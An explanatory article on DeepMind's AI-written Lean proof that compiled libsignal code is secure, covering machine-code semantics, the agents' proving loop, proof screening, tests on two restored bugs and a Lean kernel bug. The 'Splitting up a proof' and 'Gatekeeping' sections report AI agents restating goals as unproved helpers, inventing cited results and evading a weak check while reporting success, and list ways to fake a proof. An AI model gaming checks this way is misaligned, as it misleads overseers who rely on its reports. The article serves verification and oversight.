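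Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, defends verifying compiled programs even though the proofs are longer. Leip argues that a processor can be described more briefly than a programming language, which leaves people less to check by hand. But the extra work can be considerable. The standard library runs a good deal of startup code before an ordinary C program on x86 reaches its own first line, and Leip's team had to reason about a startup routine that compares two pieces of text. The version for their processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, compared with 14 instructions in a simpler library on RISC-V.

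Avoiding the compiler helps Signal's users less than it first appears to, because the phone apps are separate builds. The more practical benefit is that DeepMind's team could work with libsignal without changing it. Aeneas handles much of the Rust language but not all of it, whereas every Rust program for a 64-bit ARM phone is compiled to AArch64 instructions.

### What can still go wrong below the proof

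In the semantics, memory changes only when an instruction writes to it. In real memory chips, however, a program can flip bits in one row by rapidly reading neighbouring rows, an effect known as Rowhammer that researchers demonstrated in 2014. One flipped bit could change the result of a signature check from "invalid" to "valid" without making any theorem about the instructions false.

Real processors also guess which way a branch will go, begin the work early and undo it if the guess was wrong. The registers end up as the semantics predicts, but traces of the discarded work can remain in the processor's cache, where an attacker may detect them through timing. Nasrabadi's thesis also deals with leaks of this kind.

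The proofs also depend on the operating system. Leip's theorem assumes that Linux grants the program's requests for memory and that nothing outside interferes with the program. DeepMind's test program also runs on Linux, so its theorems need assumptions about how Linux behaves. On a phone, the operating system can read an app's memory, including its keys. Clive Robinson, who objected to the proof's length in the comments under Schneier's post, therefore argues that encryption should run on a separate device that isn't online, though he doubts that people would accept the inconvenience.

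Finally, the semantics itself can be wrong. AArch64 programs can use the lower half of x0 as a 32-bit register called w0, and writing to w0 sets the upper half of x0 to zero. Suppose x0 contains 4,294,967,301 (2³² + 5) and the program adds 1 to w0. On a real processor, x0 is now 6. If the semantics left the upper half unchanged, x0 would be 4,294,967,302 in the proof. Lean's kernel would then accept a proof that the program passes a later check that x0 is at least 1,000, but the check would fail on a real phone.

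People can look for such mistakes by running instructions on a real processor and comparing the results. Many also show up during the proof, because they make a correct program seem to malfunction and the proof fails.

A missing instruction can be harder to notice. In the semantics that Mazzucato and colleagues use, a program halts when it reaches an instruction that the semantics can't decode. A proof that the program eventually finishes its work would then fail, which would help reveal the gap. But if the program halted before Bob's phone could accept a message, the theorem about message authentication would be true only because the phone never accepted one.

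DeepMind's test with two old Signal bugs provides some evidence that the semantics does not stop programs too early. Each faulty program violated a symbolic theorem, which a program can do only by reaching the point where something goes wrong.

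## How the AI agents wrote and screened the proofs

AlphaProof Code is the third in a line of DeepMind systems that write proofs in Lean. AlphaProof solved competition problems in 2024, and AlphaProof Nexus solved open problems in mathematics in May 2026. Four of the Signal paper's nine authors also worked on Nexus.

### From olympiad problems to Signal

AlphaProof learned to write Lean proofs by trial and error. It trained on millions of problems that software had translated into Lean (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*). When a problem was especially hard, it generated millions of variants and learned from those before trying again. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad it solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, and a separate geometry system solved a fourth. This took several days of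 computing, while human contestants get nine hours.

Nexus relies mostly on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose language model. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a basic agent built from just this model and Lean. Several copies of the agent work on the same problem without sharing anything. The full version can also hand smaller steps to AlphaProof, and it keeps a shared collection of attempts. A cheaper model ranks these attempts so that later ones can build on those that look promising.

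The full version tried 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators and solved nine, two of which dated from 1970. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). The mathematician Gergely Bérczi picked suitable problems and checked solutions, according to Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems*.

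Tsoukalas and colleagues put the cost at a few hundred dollars per Erdős problem. If that applies to every problem the agent tried, each solved problem cost about 39 times as much, because the agent solved 9 of 353.

The researchers then ran the basic agent on the nine solved problems. It solved all of them, but cost more on the harder ones. AlphaProof and the shared collection therefore saved money but weren't essential for any of the nine. Tsoukalas and colleagues see a shift from specially trained systems towards simple loops around stronger general models. The comparison is a little narrow for such a broad conclusion, since it covers only problems the full version had already solved and can't show how the basic agent would have done on the rest.

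AlphaProof Code fits the same trend. Its prover agents run on Gemini Carbon, a general model newer than the one in Nexus, and the paper's abstract doesn't mention the original AlphaProof.

### The proving loop

An agent starts from a theorem without a proof. For the sign-stripping function from the beginning, which fails only on the lowest 32-bit number, the Lean file might contain:

```
theorem never_negative (x : Int32) (h : x ≠ lowest) : 0 ≤ strip x := by
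  sorry
```

The part before `:= by` is the statement that for every 32-bit number *x* except the lowest, the function's result is at least 0. The proof goes after `:= by`. Here, `sorry` is a placeholder for the missing proof, and Lean accepts it with a warning.

The agent's work could then go like this:

1. The agent replaces `sorry` with a command to treat *x* ≥ 0 and *x* < 0 separately. Lean closes the first case and reports that 0 ≤ −*x* still needs a proof in the second.
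2. The agent cites the rule that flipping the sign of a negative number gives a positive one. Lean returns an error, because the rule in its library is about ordinary whole numbers and *x* is a 32-bit number.
3. The agent adds a helper theorem: flipping the sign of a 32-bit number gives the same answer as in ordinary arithmetic, unless the number is the lowest. It proves this and then applies the rule. Lean reports no errors and nothing left to prove.

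The error in step 2 shows the agent what is missing. A person reading the same argument in English might have overlooked the gap.

In Nexus, Lean checks the file after every turn, and the agent sees any error messages in the next turn. If a session ends with a `sorry` still in the file, the agent adds a comment about what it has learned, and the next session starts from that file. The agent had up to 3,000 sessions for each Erdős problem.

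Tsoukalas and colleagues show part of a real run, on a problem that had been open since 1996. It concerns two lists of numbers:

- those with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3, which begin 0, 1, 3, 4, 9
- those with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 4, which begin 0, 1, 4, 5, 16

Adding each number in one list to each number in the other gives a third list, of sums. The question is whether the share of whole numbers that are sums always stays above some fixed level greater than zero as you count higher, or sometimes falls as close to zero as you like.

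The agent decided that the share falls towards zero and split the argument into four helper theorems. AlphaProof proved three of them in ten minutes but failed on the fourth, which contained almost all the difficulty. The agent then broke the fourth into smaller pieces, including finding powers of 3 and 4 that are close together and showing that the sums leave a gap there.

For example, 3⁵ is 243 and 4⁴ is 256. The largest number below 243 on the first list is 121, and the largest below 256 on the second is 85, so sums of these smaller numbers are at most 206. Any sum that uses a larger number from either list is at least 243, so none of the 36 numbers from 207 to 242 is a sum. The full proof uses such gaps repeatedly at larger scales. After a few more edits, AlphaProof proved all the remaining pieces in under three minutes.

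### Dividing the work among many agents

The Signal proof took the same kind of work on a far larger scale. Even working day and night for the project's entire four weeks, the agents would have had to write about 160 lines of proof a minute, not counting failed attempts, which suggests that many of them worked at once. In their abstract, Chaudhuri and colleagues call the agents a "team" but don't say how many there were or how they divided the work.

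Lean makes it fairly easy to divide the work this way. Once the statement of a helper theorem (such as the frame condition of a single routine in libsignal) is fixed, one agent can use the theorem while another is still proving it. If the statement turns out to be false, only the proofs that use it need repair.

*Vero* (2026), a study of whether AI agents can build verified software, has a smaller example of this approach. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 proved all 79 specifications of a program that maintains a Merkle tree, a structure that condenses many pieces of data into a single hash called the root. The agent wrote 99 helper theorems along the way. One specification requires that two trees of the same height, with the same data in the same order, have the same root. Its proof is two lines long because it cites a helper theorem that the agent proved in 94 lines.

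Some specifications were harder because the agent couldn't prove them directly by induction, which means showing that a claim is true at the start and stays true after every step. In one case, it had to find a stronger claim that combined five facts and prove all five together. Proofs about a ratchet also need stronger claims. To show that the key for message 1,000 is secret, the proof has to keep track of the root key and the private keys on both phones, as well as the secrecy of the key for message 999.

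The whole Merkle tree proof is 6,052 lines, less than a thousandth of the length of the Signal proof, so it can't show how well the approach works on a proof as long as Signal's.

Splitting up a proof can also go wrong. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that in failed attempts on the Erdős problems, the agent often moved the entire difficulty into one helper theorem, which restated the goal in slightly different words and had `sorry` as its proof. Telling the agent not to do this didn't stop it. In a proof of message authentication, an agent could similarly derive "Bob's phone accepts only messages that Alice sent" from a helper that reads "no attacker can make Bob's phone accept a message that Alice didn't send". The derivation would be valid, but it would prove nothing about Signal because the helper itself would be unproved.

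In other failed attempts, the agent left helpers unproved and described them as known results from the mathematical literature. The researchers found that the agent had made these results up.

### Gatekeeping

DeepMind's paper calls its screening step gatekeeping. Lean's kernel has to check each proof against the approved specification, because a Lean file can compile without errors and still not prove what somebody asked for. The sign-stripping theorem shows the main ways this can happen:

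- *An unfinished step.* The agent leaves `sorry` somewhere in the file, perhaps in a helper theorem far from the main one. Lean gives only a warning, which is easy to miss among millions of lines.
- *An added axiom.* An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. The agent could add "flipping the sign of any negative 32-bit number gives a positive one". This is false only for the lowest number, but it makes that number both negative and positive. As with contradictory assumptions, any conclusion then follows, including "Signal is secure" and "Signal is not secure".
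- *A changed statement.* The agent adds the assumption that *x* is positive, which makes the theorem nearly worthless. It could also keep the theorem's wording and change the definition of `strip`, so that the function always returns 0.
- *Interference with the check.* Lean files can contain small programs that run while Lean processes the file, and these can alter what Lean records. A file could then appear to contain a theorem that the kernel never checked.

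Unfinished steps and added axioms are easy to detect automatically because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, including those its helper lemmas use. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms. An unfinished step, marked `sorry`, appears in the list as an extra axiom.

The screening needs an untouched copy of the statement to catch changes to it. In Nexus, the user marks the parts of the file that the agent may edit. A separate validator then checks that the agent hasn't improperly changed the problem and that the proof compiles. *SafeVerify*, a public tool for the same purpose, checks a submitted Lean file against a specification and also guards against added axioms and interference by programs in the file. The comparison has to cover definitions as well as the text of the theorem, as the altered definition of `strip` shows.

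Agents sometimes take such shortcuts. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote and verified security software in Ada/SPARK, a programming language suited to this kind of proof. In one case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success. An agent that works until a check passes can exploit a loophole instead of finding a real proof, so the check has to be strict.

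*ProofGate*, an audit of published AI-written Lean proofs, reported more reassuring results. It examined 635 proofs of competition problems by two systems, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover. None contained `sorry`, and none used an added axiom beyond those that come with trusting Lean's compiler. But the developers had chosen to publish these proofs, and they are much shorter than a proof about a whole program, so there are fewer places where a gap could go unnoticed.

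DeepMind's rule of fixing the statement in advance also prevents more innocent mismatches, because a proof of any other statement doesn't count. The post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the mathematics blog Xena, covers 290 results that OpenAI had released with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, and some of the code proves an intermediate result instead, but a reader who saw only that "the proof is checked in Lean" could easily have been misled.

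Screening the proofs can't correct a specification that people approved by mistake. In the Ada/SPARK project, a key derivation with its parts in the wrong order passed every required proof.

### What people did and what they reviewed

People guided the specifications, and the agents wrote the proofs on their own. When the proof was complete, the agents reviewed it and marked places that needed human review. According to the DeepMind post that Schneier quotes, these places make up "just one percent of the codebase".

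One percent of 6.5 million lines is 65,000 lines, a lot to read carefully in a four-week project. If the paper's nine authors had split them equally over 20 working days, each would have read about 360 lines a day on top of their other work.

The marked part is also larger than the 26,000 lines of specifications and semantics that the proof takes as given, so it must include some lines that the kernel had already checked. Reading those lines can still be worthwhile, because a person may notice problems that the kernel does not check for, such as a theorem that is only vacuously true.

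The agents choose what people read. If they overlook a strange helper theorem, that does not harm the final result, because the kernel has checked every step that depends on it. Their selection matters more for the 26,000 lines, because the kernel can't find mistakes there. Human experts reviewed all the specifications in those lines, so that part did not rely on the agents' selection alone.

The work on Nexus shows two other ways to find a wrong statement. In one, the agent had to prove that the Lean definition produced the correct first few terms of an OEIS sequence before trying a conjecture about it. If the definition gave 1, 2, 4, 9 for a sequence that begins 1, 2, 4, 8, the attempt ended.

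The agent's successes could also reveal a mistake in a theorem's statement, so a surprising proof can be a good reason to reread the theorem. Two of the Erdős problems used the term "density" without specifying which of several definitions applied. After the agent found proofs using one definition, the statements were corrected to use others, and the agent solved the new versions too.

### Difficulties and missing details

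VPNLab's editors report that Google told WIRED its approach is computationally demanding, but they don't say how much computing it used. They also quote Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the paper's authors, as saying there is "a long distance to go" before the approach can scale to all software.

*AutoSpec* (Li and Wang, 2026), a study from outside DeepMind, gives a better idea of what agents find hard about this work. It tested coding agents on 159 tasks in which the program already existed and the agent had to prove that it met a specification. The agents in the Signal project likewise had to take libsignal as it was, whereas an agent that writes its own program can choose a version that is easy to prove correct. The agents in the study had trouble with the structure of proofs and with acquiring knowledge specific to verification. The second problem is understandable, because agents have far less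 verified code than ordinary code to learn from.

The public release contains the Lean development the agents produced. The abstract doesn't announce a release of the agents themselves. Outsiders can check the proof without the agents, but they can't tell from it alone how many attempts failed, how much computing the successful ones needed, or whether the agents would do as well on another program.

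## Testing the method on two old Signal bugs

DeepMind's team also took two real bugs that Signal had fixed long ago, put them back into isolated copies of the code and ran AlphaProof Code on those copies. According to VPNLab, the team wanted to check whether the system could tell good code from bad. For each faulty version, the agents produced a machine-checked proof that it was insecure.

### The two bugs

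Antipov describes both bugs briefly. The first made the program save an unsafe session state, which is the data a phone stores about a chat between messages, including the root key and current chain keys. The second broke a check on a public key when two phones set up a connection again.

Neither Antipov nor VPNLab's editors, who call the bugs "long-fixed", give dates or version numbers for the fixes. The faulty copies existed only for the experiment, so Signal's users don't need to update anything.

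Ordinary testing can easily miss a broken check. In a test chat between two phones that follow the protocol, every key is genuine, so the program behaves the same whether or not the check works. The difference appears only when someone supplies a key the program should reject.

### How to prove that a program is insecure

A security theorem is a claim about every possible run of a program, including everything the attacker might do. One bad run is enough to refute it:

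- **Secure:** in *every* run of the program, the attacker fails.
- **Insecure:** in *at least one* run of the program, the attacker succeeds.

The specification defines what counts as success, such as learning the shared key.

The sign-stripping function, which wrongly returns a negative number for the lowest 32-bit input, shows how this works in Lean. An agent could prove that the function is faulty like this:

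```
theorem sometimes_negative : ¬ ∀ x : Int32, 0 ≤ strip x := by
  intro h
  exact absurd (h lowest) (by decide)
```

The first line states that it is not true (`¬`) that the result is at least 0 for every (`∀`) 32-bit number *x*. The second line assumes that the result is always at least 0. The third applies this assumption to the lowest 32-bit number and has Lean compute the result. The result is negative, which contradicts the assumption, so the assumption is false.

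This proof is shorter than a proof of correctness because it deals with a single input. A single input can also be enough to prove machine code faulty. For example, if the small loop in the section on machine instructions had gone wrong in its ten-step run, the table of that run would have been sufficient proof.

EconoTimes, which states the result for Signal most exactly, reports that each restored bug violated a symbolic theorem, one that treats the primitives as perfect. The symbolic model suits this task well because an attack in it is a finite list of steps, each following a fixed rule, so Lean can check them one at a time. In the computational model, the agents would have had to describe an attacking program and calculate probabilities to prove that it wins noticeably more often than by guessing.

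Symbolic attacks also tend to be realistic. If each rule describes something a real attacker can do, such as decrypting a message with a stolen key, then an attack built from those rules generally works on real bytes too.

### Why failing to find a proof is different

The result would have been much less informative if the agents had worked on a faulty copy for a week and simply found no proof that it was secure. The copy could be insecure, but the theorem could also be true and too hard for them to prove, the specification could lack a needed assumption, or the description of an instruction could be wrong.

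Mathematics has well-known examples of both outcomes. Pierre de Fermat claimed in about 1637 that no two cubes of positive whole numbers add up to another cube, and likewise for every higher power. Mathematicians failed to prove the full claim for more than 350 years, until Andrew Wiles did so in the 1990s. Leonhard Euler made a related claim in 1769, which implies that four fifth powers can't add up to another fifth power. Nobody could prove that either, and in 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin published the reason:

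**27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵**

Both sides equal 61,917,364,224, and this one line of arithmetic disproved Euler's claim in 1966. Until then, the long record of failed attempts had looked much the same for his claim as for the other, which is true.

AI agents also fail often. AlphaProof Nexus didn't solve 344 of the 353 Erdős problems it attempted, but those failures don't show that the conjectures are false.

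For a program and a security theorem, the possible results are:

| What the agents produce | What follows |
|---|---|
| A proof that the program satisfies the theorem | No run breaks the guarantee, under the stated assumptions |
| A proof that the program violates the theorem | At least one run breaks the guarantee |
| No proof either way | Nothing about the program |

A failed proof attempt can suggest where a bug is, as it did for the sign-stripping function, but we know the function is wrong because it fails on the lowest number.

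The agents proved that the faulty code was insecure, which is a stronger result than failing to verify it. Some press coverage blurred this distinction. In the passage Schneier excerpts, WIRED reported that AlphaProof Code correctly identified the old vulnerabilities and showed that the protocol "could not be formally verified". A reader could easily take this to mean that the agents tried to verify the faulty code and gave up.

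The passage is misleading in other ways:

- *What the team tested.* WIRED refers to "older versions of Signal". The anoni.net community, drawing on the paper, reports that the researchers put the bugs back into an isolated copy of the code. This makes for a better experiment. An old version differs from the current one in many ways, so a different result could have many causes. If the bug is the only change, it must be the cause.
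- *What was insecure.* WIRED writes that "the protocol" could not be verified, but the researchers changed the code. The design of the Signal protocol stayed the same throughout.
- *What "identified" means.* The word suggests that the agents discovered the bugs. The researchers had chosen both bugs themselves, and neither EconoTimes nor VPNLab's editors report whether the agents knew where to look. Proving that a known bug breaks a guarantee is a different task from finding an unknown one in 140,000 machine instructions.

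### What the experiment shows

The main result is that the theorems are strong enough to exclude these two bugs, which a weaker specification could have allowed. The verified program can't contain the same violations because it satisfies the theorems that the two faulty programs violated.

Both bugs were in the code, so a proof about the design alone would have missed them. The experiment supports DeepMind's decision to reason about compiled programs.

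The test also provides some protection against theorems that are vacuously true. Two programs violated a symbolic theorem, so the theorems concerned aren't vacuously true for every program.

The theorems could still hold trivially for the correct program. Suppose the specification described the signature check wrongly, so that it rejected every signature. The correct program would then always stop before completing a handshake, and any claim about completed handshakes would be true because there were none. A program that ignored the failed check, as Apple's did, would carry on and violate the theorem. The bug test would appear to succeed even though the theorem guaranteed nothing useful about the correct program. Only a separate proof that an ordinary chat works would rule this out.

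The proofs of insecurity need the same screening as the proofs of security, since a contradictory axiom would let an agent "prove" that a secure program is insecure. Here the researchers had an independent reason to believe the results, because Signal had already acknowledged and fixed both bugs.

### Why two bugs don't give a detection rate

The agents succeeded on both bugs, but two bugs are too few to estimate what share of bugs the method catches. Even if the team had picked them at random from all of Signal's past bugs, a method that worked on only half of those bugs would still succeed on both one time in four.

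DeepMind's team also chose the bugs, and a sensible team would choose ones that its theorems should rule out. A bug in group chats, for example, would have been a poor choice because the test program has no group chats. The test would be more convincing if the team had approved the specifications before picking the bugs, because people who already have a bug in mind can make sure their specification forbids it. Antipov and EconoTimes don't report which came first.

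Each bug also tests only the theorems it violates. Similarly, the bug that Symbolic Software put into its model of Signal tested only one of six properties. EconoTimes reports that DeepMind's two bugs violated symbolic theorems, while the proofs of message authentication, forward secrecy and post-compromise security are in the computational model. The reported results therefore don't directly test the specifications of those three properties.

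A larger experiment could produce a meaningful estimate of the share of bugs the method catches. Researchers could collect every security bug that Signal has fixed in the covered code, restore each one separately and count how many violate a theorem. They could also make thousands of small changes automatically, such as deleting a check or swapping two keys, as software engineers do to evaluate their tests. Checking these changes would be slow, because some would be harmless and a failed proof wouldn't show which ones. For each change, the agents would have to prove either that the program was still secure or that it no longer was.

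Even a high rate in such an experiment would apply only to the kinds of bug the specifications describe. *DeepMind AlphaProof Code* (Ganglani, 2026) warns against reading the result as proof that Signal has no bugs, and points out that nobody checked for crashes. Suppose a malformed message made libsignal crash every time it arrived. An attacker could keep Bob from using Signal, but his phone would never accept a forgery or reveal a key, so the program could still satisfy every theorem about secrecy and authentication.

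Bugs can also be in software that a verified program depends on. The kirancodes.me article *who watches the watchers* tested a verified version of zlib, a data compression library, by fuzzing it, which means feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs. This exposed a buffer overflow, in which a program goes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. The flaw was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run. Signal's test program is written in Rust and doesn't need that runtime, but it does depend on primitives whose internal workings the proof doesn't cover. Fuzzing is a sensible way to look for flaws in those primitives.

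### No new vulnerabilities in the main run

The agents found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of the current version of libsignal that they covered. The anoni.net community attributes this finding to the same WIRED article that Schneier excerpts, so its account and Schneier's don't independently confirm each other.

How much this finding means depends on the kind of vulnerability. It adds nothing to the proof for flaws that would violate one of the theorems. If the theorems are true of the test program, the program has no such flaws, and a sound kernel would reject every attempt to prove a theorem that such a flaw made false. This guarantee is much stronger than what a security audit usually provides, because auditors look for a limited time and may miss something.

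For every other kind of flaw, the finding of "no new vulnerabilities" is weaker evidence than the same finding from an ordinary audit. An auditor who comes across a crash or a timing leak will normally report it, but the agents were trying to prove particular theorems and had no reason to stop at a flaw that didn't block a proof. So the finding shouldn't reassure anyone about side channels or the internals of the primitives.

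A weakness can also end up among the assumptions, as the lowest number did in the sign-stripping example. Chaudhuri and colleagues left libsignal's code unmodified, so the assumptions are worth reading closely for remaining weaknesses. One example is the post-compromise theorem's condition about the next key update, which reflects a known limit of the Double Ratchet rather than a new vulnerability.

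It also isn't surprising that the team found nothing new. Researchers have studied Signal's protocol for a decade, and the serious flaws that Truong and colleagues reported in 2026 were in usernames and sealed sender, which the proof doesn't cover. The clean result is good news for Signal, but it is little evidence of how well AlphaProof Code would find unknown bugs. Code that fewer people had examined would be a better test.

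## Checking the published proof: what must be trusted and who has looked

DeepMind put its Lean files in a public repository on the code-sharing site GitHub, so nobody has to take Google's word that the proof is valid. Chaudhuri and colleagues link to the repository, called code-verification, from their paper. According to Newzroom dot Africa, the release includes the specifications, theorems and proofs, and security teams can replay the proofs themselves. (Newzroom's own links lead to two other DeepMind projects, so it's better to start from the paper.)

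A successful rerun shows that Lean accepts the files. How much we can conclude about Signal from this depends on the trusted base, which is everything the proof relies on but does not check.

### What a reader has to trust

The trusted base consists of the 26,000 lines of specifications and machine-code semantics, Lean itself and a few more ordinary things:

| Part | What could be wrong | How to check it |
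|---|---|---|
| Specifications and definitions | The theorem promises less than it seems to | Read them |
| AArch64 semantics | An instruction has a different effect on a real processor | Compare it with ARM's manual and with real processors |
| The program's bytes | They come from a different program | Build the test program again and compare |
| Lean's logic | It contains a contradiction | Prove that it is as sound as ordinary set theory |
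| Lean's kernel | A bug lets a false proof through | Run other kernels |
| The tools around the kernel | They show the reader something other than what the kernel checked | Use separate tools to compare the two |

The Rust compiler isn't in the table because the theorems are about its output.

The elaborator translates the Lean that people write into the more basic form that the kernel checks. The Ethereum Foundation lists it among the things people usually have to trust, while Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, calls it untrusted by design. They can both be right, because the kernel should reject the result if the elaborator mistranslates a proof, but if it mistranslates the *statement*, the kernel may accept a valid proof of something other than what the reader saw on the screen.

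The Ethereum Foundation's list comes from a review of another Lean-verified system, which the company Succinct made. That verification had known limitations, and people later found more gaps that nobody had listed. Outside review is still necessary, though a short trusted base makes it manageable.

### Can anybody read it all?

The kernel's check answers most of the complaint that Clive Robinson made under Schneier's post about the proof's length, but not all of it.

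The 26,000 trusted lines would still take one person 130 hours to read, or more than three working weeks, at 200 lines an hour, a reasonable pace for careful code review. Few people know cryptography, Lean and ARM processors well enough to judge every line. Reviewers can split the work, since someone who knows ARM can compare the semantics with the manual without knowing what a ratchet is. But at least one person has to understand how the parts fit together.

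Robinson also asked who could take it all in, and probably nobody can. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority. He doesn't think he knows a result until he has studied it and convinced himself.

His objection matters more in mathematics, where people want to know why a theorem is true, than it does for Alice, who mainly needs the theorem about her messages to be true. Still, an argument that Signal's engineers could follow would show them which parts of the code they can safely change. With 6.5 million lines written by agents, they may instead have to change the code and check whether the proof still works.

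Robinson's last doubt was about how language models handle things that weren't in their training data. This matters only for the specifications that models helped draft, since the kernel rejects invalid proofs.

### Does the Lean statement match the claim?

On 12 November, two days after DeepMind's announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published the Xena post about what "checked in Lean" means. Buzzard was writing about mathematics, mainly the 722 papers that OpenAI had released in October, but his four questions suit any large proof written by AI:

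1. Does the Lean statement match the claim in ordinary language?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

Buzzard uses a version of Fermat's Last Theorem to show how easily a statement can go wrong. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false even though it compiles.

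In this case the mistake would soon be noticed, because nobody could prove the statement. Buzzard gives a much larger example, the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of a certain kind of symmetry. The AI company Axiom has proved it in Lean. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked all of the most intricate ones carefully. He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a definition had left out one of the groups, for example, the list would be incomplete and the theorem false.

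The same reasoning gives less support to the Signal proof, which has more than four times as many trusted lines. A mistake in a security specification often makes the theorem easier to prove. For example, if the definition of the attacker accidentally left out the ability to replay old messages, the theorem would still be true and the agents would prove it sooner. The proof is therefore good evidence that the specified guarantees aren't too strong for the code to meet, but it doesn't show that they are strong enough to make the code secure. To judge that, readers have to rely on DeepMind's reviewers and, to a lesser extent, on the test with two old bugs, or read the specifications themselves.

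The small site Artificial Wasteland applied Buzzard's questions to its own work and found the first hardest to pass. The site's *The Footprint Moved* describes 26 Lean files behind pages that presented their results as machine-checked. Six kernels accepted all 26, but thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the files proved.

### Does it compile, and does it prove that statement?

To compile the Signal proof, an outsider needs a copy of the repository, the right version of Lean and probably a very large computer. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer quickly ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled. The Signal proof is half as long but won't necessarily need half as much memory, because memory use depends on how the files are organised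 and how much calculation each step involves. An ordinary laptop is still unlikely to be enough.

Buzzard first put Anthropic's code in a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the computer, because a program inside a Lean file could in theory delete everything on the disk.

The version of Lean matters because the language keeps changing, and an unchanged proof can fail or depend on different axioms when someone checks it a year later. Under the newest release, two of Artificial Wasteland's 26 files no longer compiled. Eight unedited theorems in the other files depended on an additional standard axiom, though their meaning was the same. Anyone repeating DeepMind's work should therefore start with the release its team used.

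Once the code compiles, an outside reviewer has to check that it proves the right statement. DeepMind's own screening was meant to ensure this. To repeat that check, the reviewer can copy the specifications into a separate file, read them there, and use a tool called comparator to confirm that the theorem in the finished proof matches the copy.

The reviewer should also have Lean list the axioms behind each main theorem. The list can reveal unfinished steps, invented axioms and uses of a command called `native_decide`. When a proof step depends on a long calculation, the kernel can do the calculation itself, but this may be slow. With `native_decide`, Lean instead compiles the calculation into an ordinary fast program and accepts the program's answer as true. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out, readers must then trust the compiler too.

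A proof about 140,000 machine instructions involves a lot of calculation, so such a shortcut is tempting. If `native_decide` appeared in the list for one of the Signal theorems, the theorem could still be true, but readers would have to trust more than the 26,000 lines and the kernel.

### The kernel bug of summer 2026

Buzzard's fourth question would have seemed far-fetched a year earlier. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. The conjecture says that if you take any positive whole number, halve it if it is even or triple it and add 1 if it is odd, and keep repeating this, you will eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, you get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has found an exception.

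Kumar's proof was wrong, but it had no unfinished steps and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did nanoda, an independent kernel written in a different programming language. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains how the proof passed both checks.

Lean users define new kinds of data by listing the ways to build them. For example, a folder on a computer could be defined as a name and a list of other folders. This definition is nested, because "folder" appears inside another kind of data, the list. Checking nested definitions requires complicated bookkeeping, and in one rare case the kernel dropped part of the definition without checking it. A malformed expression in that part could lead to a proof of `False`, a statement that is never true, and any conclusion can be proved from `False`.

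Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short example and reported the bug on 28 July. The developers had a fix ready an hour later. An ordinary Lean file could not have triggered the bug by accident, because the elaborator catches the malformed expression. To trigger it, somebody had to write a program that passed the definition directly to the kernel. This is why years of normal use had not exposed the bug, even though more than 9,000 projects on GitHub depend on Lean, according to its developers.

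nanoda did check the part that the official kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug of its own, and Kumar's proof happened to avoid both checks. The nanoda bug had been public, and fixed, for a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar believes that the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. A third kernel, lean4lean, was affected too, because its authors had copied this part of the design from the official one.

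Lawrence Paulson, who co-created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, took this as evidence against relying on second kernels. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) compares them to a spare car that you tow everywhere, only to find that it doesn't work when your own breaks down. He knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel missed. He thinks it's safer to build a kernel on very few rules and derive complicated things like nested definitions from them. He recommends HOL Light, the system behind Amazon's machine-code proofs, to people who care most about this.

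Paulson is right that a smaller kernel leaves less room for mistakes, but independent kernels also help if people keep them current and they aren't copies of one another. Two days after Paulson wrote, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used a security-specialised AI system to find several more programming mistakes in Lean's kernel. nanoda caught all of them. An up-to-date nanoda would also have rejected Kumar's proof.

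Lean's developers responded by adding more kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes how a single command now rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others. One of these, con-leche, comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, as long as ordinary set theory is free of contradictions. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote con-leche and its proof under close supervision by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. The proof is slightly circular because it is written in Lean and relies on the official kernel, but a bug in that kernel would undermine the proof only if the proof happened to rely on that bug.

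The Signal proof could exploit a kernel bug. DeepMind's agents had to keep working until Lean accepted their proofs, and agents in other projects have exploited weak checks. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. The agents would also have had no reason to look for one if they could prove the theorems honestly. Still, it would be unwise to rely on this when it is easy to check the proof with a few more kernels.

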